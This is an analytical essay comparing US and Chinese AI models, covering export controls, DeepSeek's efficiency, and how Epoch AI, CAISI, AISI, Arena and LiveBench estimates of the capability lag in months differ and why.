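DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800 chips, which met the limits of the October 2022 rule, so that rule failed to prevent the training of a model of V3's size. The two models are much weaker evidence about the 2023 rule, because Nvidia had sold H800s legally until then.

Hunyuan-Large is a better test of the 2023 rule, and it supports Gupta and colleagues only in part. They put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its rated 16-bit speed is about 15 per cent of the H100's. Training Hunyuan-Large took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At a third of rated speed, that would take 12.4 million GPU-hours on H20s or 1.9 million on H800s. A company as rich as Tencent can afford that, since 10,000 H20s would finish in under two months. So the 2023 rule didn't prevent training on this scale, but it meant that the same run needed several times as many chips, which matters more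 as runs grow.

Better software also can't fully offset the export controls, because American labs can use it too. DeepSeek published its methods, and a lab with fifty times as many chips can apply the same savings to a much larger model. Efficiency reduces the computing needed to reach a given level of capability, but the side with more hardware keeps its advantage unless extra computing has stopped being useful.

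OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a hundred times that of DeepSeek-V3. It scored 137.2, less than a point above V3, and xAI's Grok 3 had a similar result from a similar amount of compute. For non-reasoning models at that time, denying Chinese labs the largest training runs seems to have held them back very little. This supports critics of the export controls better than R1's price does.

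#### The trend in efficiency

By Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek improved faster than Amodei's trend of a fourfold gain per year. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after 14 months with about a twentieth of the compute, while the trend would predict about a fifth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, used an estimated 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Six months later, V3 used an eighth of that, while the trend would predict half, and it has a higher index score. Amodei found V3 to be on trend because he counted from when Sonnet was trained rather than released, and because he judged V3 to be the weaker model.

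These ratios are rough, because Epoch AI marks its estimate for Sonnet "speculative" and V3's score includes the March version. Microsoft also got a high score from little compute. Its Phi-4, released in December 2024, scored 130.8 with 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than V2 had used. However, Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on text generated by bigger models, and its score is very uncertain.

On public figures, DeepSeek was more efficient than the trend implied, but the leading American labs rarely publish their compute, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek was more efficient than they were. In the 36Kr interview in mid-2024, Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed half of the gap to model design and training and half to data. V3 came out five months later and may have closed much of this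 gap.

It is also uncertain whether the controls pushed Chinese labs towards efficiency. Jin and colleagues find that Chinese research shifted towards compute-saving topics after the 2022 rule, relative to other countries. They present this as an association, and the growing cost of running chatbots would have encouraged similar work. The clearest case of a direct effect is the communication software that DeepSeek wrote for the H800's slow links.

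#### The cost of copying

Good evidence supports the claim that reasoning was cheap to copy. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000, for 147,000 GPU-hours, or about 5 per cent of the cost of training V3. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys smaller-scale replications from the first months, including a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi and others with as few as 1.5 billion parameters. Several of these replications started from models that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs, so they are weaker evidence that the method works without those outputs. Xiaomi, however, applied reinforcement learning directly to its own base model.

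The low price applied only to labs that already had a strong base model. At the start of training, R1-Zero answered AIME problems correctly 15.6 per cent of the time, and without those early successes the training would have had little to reward. In January 2025 few organisations outside the United States had a base model as good as V3. People dispute how much of V3's ability came from text written by OpenAI's models.

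R1 also matched a model that was no longer OpenAI's best. OpenAI had announced o3 and published the model's first test results on December 20, 2024, a month before R1's release. The version of o3 released in April 2025 scored 146.8, more than seven points above R1, although OpenAI had changed the model since the announcement. The four-month lag between o1-preview and R1 therefore doesn't reflect the much stronger reasoning model that OpenAI already had in January 2025.

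## Estimates of the gap in months, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, Epoch AI and government testers in the United States and Britain published several estimates of the typical lag between Chinese models and the frontier, most of them between four and eight months. Comparing two models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview, gives the lag on the day the Chinese model is released. To estimate the typical lag, researchers also need a rule for counting the lag on days between releases and a common scale for models that were given different tests. The estimates cover different skills and models, and a small change in the counting rule can move the result by two months.

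### How Epoch AI counts the months

Epoch AI calculates the lag between China and the United States from its capabilities index, in four steps:

1. For each country, list the models that had the country's highest score when they came out.
2. Drop the first model on each list, LLaMA-65B for the United States and Baichuan1-7B for China. The index data start in January 2023, and these two were probably not at the true frontier.
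3. For each day, take the score of the best Chinese model and find how long ago the leading US model last had the same score or a lower one. Scores within one point of each other count as the same.
4. Average the results over all the days for which both countries have a value.

Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed the frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap was widest in May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 came out. The newest models in the data date from December 2025, and none of the Chinese ones had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

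Under this rule, the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model. On July 25, 2025, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3, more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had taken the lead about four months earlier. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot then released four more models with scores between 144.6 and 145.3. None matched o3, which scored 146.8, so by the end of December the lag had grown to about nine months.

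The phrase "how long ago" can be read in two ways. When DeepSeek released R1, the last US record-holder it had matched was o1-preview, which was 130 days old. But o1-preview had kept the record until OpenAI released o1, only about six weeks before R1. R1 was therefore about four months behind, counting from o1-preview's release, or about six weeks behind, counting from the day o1 overtook o1-preview. Epoch AI's minimum of four months is too long for the second reading, so its US–China figures apparently count from the release of the matched model.

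### One scale for models that took different tests

Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, and the models of 2023 never took many of the tests used in 2026. Epoch AI's index deals with this by a method related to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. It gives each AI model a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

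score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50 per cent. Software finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the recorded scores. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models have taken the benchmarks used for each. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

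Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly sampling from its benchmark scores, with some scores appearing several times and others not at all, and refitting its statistical model to each sample. The spread of the results gives a range for each AI model. In the US–China data, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 144.6 (range 141.0 to 147.2) and GPT-5.2 scores 152.0 (range 148.8 to 157.2). The ranges don't overlap, so GPT-5.2 was very probably the more capable of these two models from December 2025.

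The gap in months is much less certain. At its central score, DeepSeek-V3.2 was about eight months behind at release, counting from the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its true score were at the top of its range, it would have matched Grok 4, which was less than five months old. If it were at the bottom, it would have matched only o1-preview, which was more than 14 months old. This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty because it treats the US scores as exact, when adding or removing a benchmark tends to move the scores of similar models together. Still, three-point errors are common in the index and can change a lag by several months.

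Epoch AI also revises old scores as new results come in. In the data it used on September 1, 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 has risen to 146.5 and o3 to 147.1. These scores are within a point of each other, so by the one-point rule a Chinese model did match o3 in 2025. The newer data also include a separate score for the original DeepSeek-V3 of December 2024, which is 133.1, four points below the March 2025 version.

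### What US government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its first comparison on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, Anthropic's Opus 4 and two smaller OpenAI models on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best US model beat DeepSeek-V3.1 on almost every performance test. The difference was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best US model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. CAISI did not convert these differences into months.

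CAISI also gave no estimate in months for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested in November 2025 and judged the most capable Chinese model at its release. But the scores that CAISI (2025) published imply a lag of at least five and a half months on some tasks, because Kimi K2 Thinking scored lower than Opus 4, which was already that old. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56 per cent of the software repairs in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 67 per cent for Opus 4, and it was also behind on both sets of hacking tasks. In graduate-level science and competition mathematics, however, it scored higher than Opus 4, so a single figure for its lag would have hidden a large difference between subjects.

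CAISI's first published figure in months concerned DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. CAISI (2026) found that its capabilities were similar to GPT-5's and about eight months behind the frontier. Like Epoch AI, CAISI used item response theory, but it worked with individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. The probability that model i solves task j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

where θ is the model's capability and δ the task's difficulty. All tasks have the same slope, which keeps the model simple but assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains, and within a domain to each benchmark, so the three mathematics tests together count as much as the single hacking test.

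CAISI then expresses capability on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times those of V4 Pro. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.6, which scores 999, about 76 per cent.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put Zhipu's new model level overall with GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before GLM-5.2. The table gives the scores from both evaluations in per cent.

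| Test | Test items | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | private | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | public | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| FrontierScience, olympiad and research science | public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
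| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | public | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, mathematics | public | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024, mathematics | public | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025, mathematics | public | 99 | 94 | 96 | 98 |

Opus 4.6 was less than three months old when DeepSeek released V4 Pro. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, but was 14 to 17 points behind on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Most of the eight-month gap therefore comes from long, tool-based tasks and abstract puzzles. The mathematics tests now barely distinguish these models, because all of them score above 90 per cent.

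The change from eight months to six is only weak evidence that the gap narrowed between April and June 2026. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly, and the two models scored about the same on PortBench.

Epoch AI's index supports CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro. In the September 2026 data, V4 Pro scores 149.2, within a point of GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old when V4 Pro came out. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scores 151.0, just ahead of GPT-5 Pro, which was then about six and a half months old. An estimate based on one company's model can therefore overstate the country's lag.

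### Can the government results be trusted?

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first one, in NIST's announcement, as proof that "American AI dominates". Given this political role, CAISI could choose tests on which Chinese models do badly, but it says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report favoured V4 Pro, which scored about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. That would mean a lag of only two months.

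The strongest reason to prefer CAISI's figure is that PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set it used are not public. A developer can raise its model's score on a public benchmark by training on the questions or tuning the model to a well-known format, but it doesn't get this advantage on hidden questions. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 36 points behind on the hidden PortBench. Training on public questions could explain this pattern, but so could a real weakness in longer programming tasks, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Outsiders also can't check PortBench, because CAISI has not released it.

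CAISI ran both Chinese models on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings and reproduced their published results on at least one science test, which makes it less likely that they did worse because of poor testing. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a special prompt from Zhipu, without which the scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent. All models used the same simple agent software and had the same limits on the amount of text they could process. An equal limit can still favour a model that needs fewer steps, so the size of the gap would probably change with a higher limit.

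The record of published tests is also patchy. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. NIST's announcement covering R1 came eight months after the model's release, by which time DeepSeek had replaced it twice.

### Hacking tests in Britain and the United States

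*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The tests included separate hacking tasks and attacks on simulated networks. AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023, and The Decoder, a technology news site, describes this as its first public estimate of the gap between open and closed models in this field.

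CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. CAISI found the model six months behind overall, but similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was a little over four months old. The British range therefore can't be used as an estimate of the general lag. A lab can also improve quickly at hacking by training heavily on programming, without catching up in other subjects.

The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 soon after Moonshot introduced it on July 16, 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests:

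- ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models managed it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.
- "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over, in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

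The institutes did not give Kimi K3's lag in months. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. The earlier CAISI report scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent on the same benchmark, so small differences between runs are weak evidence. The network test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it is better suited to ranking models than to predicting their success against a real company.

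#### Time horizons

METR, an American research organisation, compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2025 METR judged that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could work autonomously about as well as frontier models from late 2024, which implies a lag of roughly half a year.

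*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of research on hacking tasks, reports that Zhipu's GLM-5, released in February 2026, lagged the frontier by 5.7 months. The best closed models had a time horizon of just over three hours. The frontier horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so this lag would mean that GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as those models could.

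The same summary shows how much such results depend on the number of tokens a model may use in testing. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex retry its failed tasks with up to 10 million tokens, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. On the trend since 2024, the frontier would need about ten months to improve that much. A lag of under six months is therefore smaller than the effect of raising the token limit for one model, and it means little unless both sides were tested with the same limit.

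### Why eight points came out as four months

In its study of open-weight models from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of them were four months behind the frontier on average, with an average score gap of 8 points. Chinese labs made the leading open models throughout this period, beginning with DeepSeek-V3.2 and ending with Kimi K2.6, so the study also describes the gap between the countries. But the two results seem to disagree. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that speed 8 points take

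8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

Epoch AI itself compares the 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the three-month difference comes from how the study defines catching up. It counts an open model as level with an older frontier model if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the resampled data sets. An open model can therefore count as level with a rival that is probably better, as long as the difference isn't statistically clear. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher central score, the average lag rose by two months, to six.

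The rest can come from the uneven pace of the frontier. The top score stays flat for weeks and then jumps, whereas dividing by 14 points a year assumes steady progress. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, 2026, that model scored 159.4 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. At 14 points a year, the gap of almost 8 points equals 6.6 months. But the top US score had stayed near 150 from August until November 18, 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5. Until that day no US model had a higher central score than Kimi K2.6's, so by the stricter rule the lag was 5.1 months. If the looser rule also treats Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro as matched, because their scores are only 2 to 3 points higher, the lag is measured from the next US record, in February 2026, and falls to two and a half months.

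The four-month figure measures the time since the US lead became statistically clear, and the six-month figure measures the time since a US model first had a better central score. Six months is the better estimate of the gap, and four is closer to a lower limit. Epoch AI says both may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on the public ones that supply most of the index's data, and because American labs do not always release their best models.

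Epoch AI's US–China rule also treats scores within one point of each other as equal, which can affect the estimated lag. One point represents only 26 days of progress at 14 points a year, or two months at the 6 points a year seen before reasoning models, but it can decide which model counts as matched. In the September 2026 data, GLM-5.2 scores 152.02 and Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.06, so the difference exceeds the one-point margin by 0.04 points. GLM-5.2 therefore matches only GPT-5 Pro, which was over eight months old when GLM-5.2 came out. If GLM-5.2 had scored 0.04 points higher, the lag would have been seven months.

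In an earlier study of open models, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, while its US–China average for nearly the same period is seven months. One reason for the difference is that the best open models were not always Chinese. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4o in July 2024, about two months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. At that time, the best Chinese model was still at the level of GPT-4.

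### The estimates side by side

In the September 2026 data, Kimi K3 scores 157.3, which counts as level with GPT-5.3 Codex under the one-point rule. That US model was just over five months old when Moonshot introduced K3. No Chinese model in the data had passed K3 by September 1, so the lag had grown to almost seven months by then. K3 trailed the leading US model, Claude Fable 5, by about 5 points, compared with an average gap of 8 for open models earlier in the year. At 14 points a year, 5 points correspond to a little over four months.

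Politicians use similar figures, sometimes without a method. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna says that Chinese models are "potentially only 3-6 months behind" (Khanna 2026).

The table lists the estimates by date. Where testers named a comparable US model but gave no number of months, the table gives a lag calculated from the release dates.

| Date | Source | Models and domain | Method | Lag |
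|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | METR | DeepSeek, autonomous tasks | comparison with older US models | roughly 6 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | open against closed, general, since January 2023 | average on the index | 3 months |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | China against US, general, since 2023 | average on the index, one-point tolerance | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking, software and hacking | still behind Opus 4; release dates | more than 5.5 months |
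| Early 2026 | *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5, hacking | length of tasks completed | 5.7 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek's own results | V4 Pro, general | public tests that DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | item response theory, some hidden tests | about 8 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | open against closed, general | average on the index, 5 per cent rule | 4 months |
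| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | open against closed, general | average on the index, higher central score | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general | level with GPT-5.2; release dates | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | level with Opus 4.6; release dates | about 4 months |
| Most of 2025 | AISI | open against closed, hacking | comparison with older closed models | 6 to 10 months |
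| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | comparison with older closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| August 2026 | Khanna | Chinese models, general | none given | 3 to 6 months |
| September 1, 2026 | Epoch AI's data | Kimi K3, general | one-point rule applied to the scores | 5 months at release, almost 7 by September 1 |

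## Why other scores showed near parity in 2026

Most estimates for 2025 and 2026 put Chinese models four to eight months behind, but the two best-known figures of 2026 put the gap at about 3 per cent. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published a figure of 2.7 per cent in April, and Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, published one of 3 per cent in October. Both figures come from real test results, but neither means that Chinese models were 97 per cent as capable as American ones.

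### Stanford's 2.7 per cent

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the gap between US and Chinese models "has effectively closed". The evidence comes from Arena (formerly LMArena), a website where people compare chatbots. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with a rating of 1,503. This was 2.7 per cent higher than the 1,464 of the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

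A visitor to Arena types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or for a tie. Arena turns the votes into ratings with a formula borrowed from chess, where players know it as the Elo system. The probability that a voter prefers model A to model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. This is the same kind of curve that Epoch AI and CAISI use, with a rival model in place of a test, and software again finds the ratings that best fit all the results. A tie counts as half a win for each side. A lead of 100 points means that voters should prefer the stronger model 64 per cent of the time, and a lead of 400 points means 91 per cent.

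For the 39 points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0, the formula gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.556.

Claude should win about 55.6 per cent of voters' comparisons. Someone comparing only these two models would need roughly 300 votes to distinguish that result from an even split with the usual 95 per cent confidence.

The formula depends only on the difference between the ratings. Arena could therefore add the same number to every rating without changing any prediction, but the percentage gap would change a lot.

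| Added to every rating | Top US model | Top Chinese model | Gap as a percentage | Voters prefer the US model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 55.6% |
| 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 55.6% |
| −1,000 | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 55.6% |
| −1,400 | 103 | 64 | 61% | 55.6% |

Celsius temperatures have the same problem. 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero point is a convention. The percentage also depends on which rating one divides by. Stanford HAI gives the 49-point gap between the best closed and best open-weight models as 3.3 per cent in one place and 3.4 per cent in another.

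News reports made the figure more misleading. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" and contrasted this with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older numbers are differences in the share of test questions answered correctly, so they are not comparable with a ratio of Arena ratings.

The 39-point gap is more useful when expressed as the time the leading US models took to gain that many points. By Stanford HAI's figures, the top US rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or 98 points in 13 months. At that pace, 39 points take about five months. This estimate assumes that Arena's scale stayed fixed over the year, but it is close to the lags that other methods give. Much of the apparent conflict between "effectively closed" and "about half a year behind" therefore arises because the first describes the gap in points and the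 second in months.

A small difference in votes can also hide a large difference in ability, because many requests are easy. Suppose two models do equally well on 80 per cent of requests, and voters prefer the stronger one 78 per cent of the time on the rest. Overall, they would prefer it 55.6 per cent of the time, which is the rate a 39-point lead implies. Arena's ratings put the American companies close together too. In March 2026 OpenAI's best model was 22 points behind Anthropic's and only 17 ahead of ByteDance's.

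The AI Index also claims that US and Chinese models have "traded places" at the top several times since early 2025. Its Arena ratings for February 2025 put OpenAI's o1 slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1, at 1,405 to 1,400, although one passage says DeepSeek had briefly surpassed the best US systems by then.

### Bloomberg's 3 per cent

The Bloomberg figure rests on one DeepSeek model and one benchmark. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the analyst Robert Lea compared DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September, with Anthropic's best model. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's scored 83.4, a gap of just under 3 per cent. Lea put the gap at about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year.

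LiveBench covers mathematics, programming, reasoning, data analysis, language and following instructions. A program marks the answers against known solutions, without human voters or a second model as judge. LiveBench's organisers write new questions from recent competitions, research papers and news to keep developers from training on them. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind record scores, they replace about a sixth of the questions each month, and the current version has 21 sets of tasks in seven categories.

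LiveBench scores have a real zero, because a model can get everything wrong, so the gap between two scores can meaningfully be expressed as a percentage. The percentage still depends on whether one counts the points a model earned or the points it lost. DeepSeek's model was 18.9 points short of full marks and Anthropic's was 16.6 points short, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14 per cent larger. That is probably the more relevant figure for someone who has to check and repair a model's mistakes.

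The fall from 15 per cent to 3 is more striking than the final figure, but it is hard to interpret because the test changes every month and a gap in points tends to shrink as both scores approach 100. Lea himself warned that such rankings shift. DeepSeek's model came sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

The same model ranks differently on other tests, so an analyst could call it a world leader or middling and cite accurate figures for either. Vals AI (2026), an American company that tests models on professional work, placed it 15th of 56 on its overall index with 57.9 per cent. It was the best open-weight model, a fraction ahead of Kimi K3, and the 14 models above it were all closed. On individual tests, it ranked first of 34 on SkillsBench and 51st of 143 on another.

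### Why the measures disagree

Benchmarks separate models best when the models get about half the tasks right. By CAISI's ratings, GPT-5.5 should be 43 percentage points ahead on a test where DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the tasks. If V4 Pro solves 96 per cent, GPT-5.5 should solve 99.7 per cent, so the same difference in ability produces a gap of less than four points.

MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU examination, had reached that stage by early 2026. Stanford HAI lists four Chinese models among the top 15, all of which scored between 87 and 91.2 per cent. The third-placed model, o1, dated from December 2024 but ranked above the much newer GPT-5.2, so the exact order at the top meant little. Some of the remaining errors on such tests may also be due to faulty questions. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in all nine widely used benchmarks it examined.

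On ARC-AGI-2, the abstract-puzzle test, the top 15 scores ranged from 38.5 to 84.6 per cent, and none belonged to a Chinese model. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which ranked sixth on MMLU-Pro, was not on the list. But the list makes the American lead look larger than it is, because it includes different settings of the same model as separate entries. The 15 entries cover only seven models from three companies, so a Chinese model could have ranked eighth without appearing.

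#### Familiar questions

Training on public test questions can raise a model's score, and a study by Corrêa and colleagues, which Stanford HAI summarises, shows how much familiarity alone can matter. The researchers gave models 360 planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a required order. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 and Google's Gemini solved 155. The researchers then scrambled the problems' descriptions while keeping the underlying logic. Gemini's total fell to 146, but R1's fell to 93. GPT-5, another American model, also lost about a quarter of its total, falling from 205 to 152.

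The two models scored about the same on the familiar problems, but their scores differed widely on the disguised ones. This does not show that DeepSeek trained R1 on the test, because R1 may have relied more than the other model on the usual wording.

LiveBench reduces the risk that models have already seen the questions but can't remove it. *LiveBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, says that its organisers published all the questions. If they replace a sixth each month, most of the questions in use at any time are ones developers could already have seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-2, reports record scores only on unpublished questions, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

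#### What voters like

Arena's voters can reward answers that are longer, better formatted or more pleasant to read, even if they are less accurate. The AI Index uses a version of the ratings that removes the estimated effect of length and formatting on votes. The effect of a confident tone is harder to remove, and many voters lack the time or knowledge to check a difficult answer.

Companies can also adapt their models to Arena. In a 2025 study cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues found that developers could test model variants there privately, and that training on Arena-style data improved results on tests derived from Arena. Meta faced criticism that year for using specialised variants of Llama 4 to improve its ranking, but disputed the claims. American companies can adapt their models too, so it is unclear whether the practice makes the gap between the countries look smaller or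 larger.

Arena's vote ranks Chinese models differently from tests with checkable answers. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 tied for second place with 75.8 per cent, one point behind Claude Opus 4.5. Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 were also in the top ten. None of these three models was in the top 15 of Arena's text ranking in early 2026. The only Chinese model in that top 15 was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, which was not in the top ten on SWE-bench.

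#### Longer tasks

Small differences in reliability become large when a task has many steps. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 20 steps without an error in 82 per cent of attempts. At 97 per cent per step, the figure is 54 per cent. A test of single steps would show a gap of only two points between these models, far smaller than the gap on the whole task.

Two finance tests run by Vals AI show a similar pattern for Kimi K2.5. On CorpFin, which consists of questions about credit agreements that can exceed 200 pages, it came first with 68.3 per cent, and about five points separated the top 15 models. On Finance Agent, which tests a junior analyst's work of finding information and making projections, it came 15th with 50.6 per cent. It was nearly 13 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 but less than two behind GPT-5, so not every American model was far ahead.

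Results are similar on Google's programming benchmark for Android. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists GPT-6 Astra at 28, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max at 14 and Kimi K3 at 12. The uncertainty ranges are wide (13 to 42 for Astra and 5 to 24 for Qwen), so the true difference between those two could be much smaller. Each model also worked with its own developer's agent software, so the scores partly reflect that software.

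#### Models that labs have not released

Arena, LiveBench and CAISI's comparison over time all rank models that the public can use. When DeepSeek released R1, it was about four points behind o1 on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. But it was 16 points behind the 87.7 per cent scored by o3, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released.

Chinese labs may hold back models too, and outsiders have no systematic data on which country's labs wait longer.

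### Are the harder tests fairer?

Hard, hidden tests usually show a larger American lead than Arena or LiveBench, but they also have weaknesses. Outsiders cannot inspect the questions for mistakes or for topics that suit one side. American organisations run most of the hidden tests in these comparisons, and many of the professional ones concern American tax certificates or North American court cases. A Chinese lab that builds models mainly for Chinese customers has little reason to train them on these subjects.

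Hidden test questions can still leak. CAISI calls its ARC-AGI-2 questions "semi-private" because a limited number of outside parties may have seen them. An evaluator normally has to send questions to the developer's servers to test a closed model, but it can run an open-weight model itself, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If some questions leaked through developers' servers, American developers would have had more opportunity to benefit, though there is no evidence that any of them did.

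The test set-up also affects scores. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, probably because it uses different instructions, agent software and limits on text. This need not favour either country, but a model tuned for particular software may lose more points than its rivals when tested with different software.

Chinese models do not always trail American ones on new questions. The CaseLaw benchmark uses recent court decisions that most models could not have seen in training. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 65.7 per cent on it, ahead of Arena's leader, Claude Opus 4.6, at 62.1 but behind GPT-5.1, which led with 73.4. No single test, hidden or public, reliably ranks the two countries. The case for an American lead of several months is strong because indices that combine many tests agree on it and Arena's ratings are consistent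 with it.

### What Chinese lab leaders said

Some of the people building China's best models were more cautious than either Stanford HAI or Bloomberg. In January 2026 several of them spoke at the AGI Next summit in Beijing, and The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* summarises their views:

- Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent.
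- Jie Tang of Zhipu, who had led Wu Dao and GLM-130B, warned that the gap might be growing.
- Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. He considered the lack of advanced chipmaking machines the main technical obstacle.

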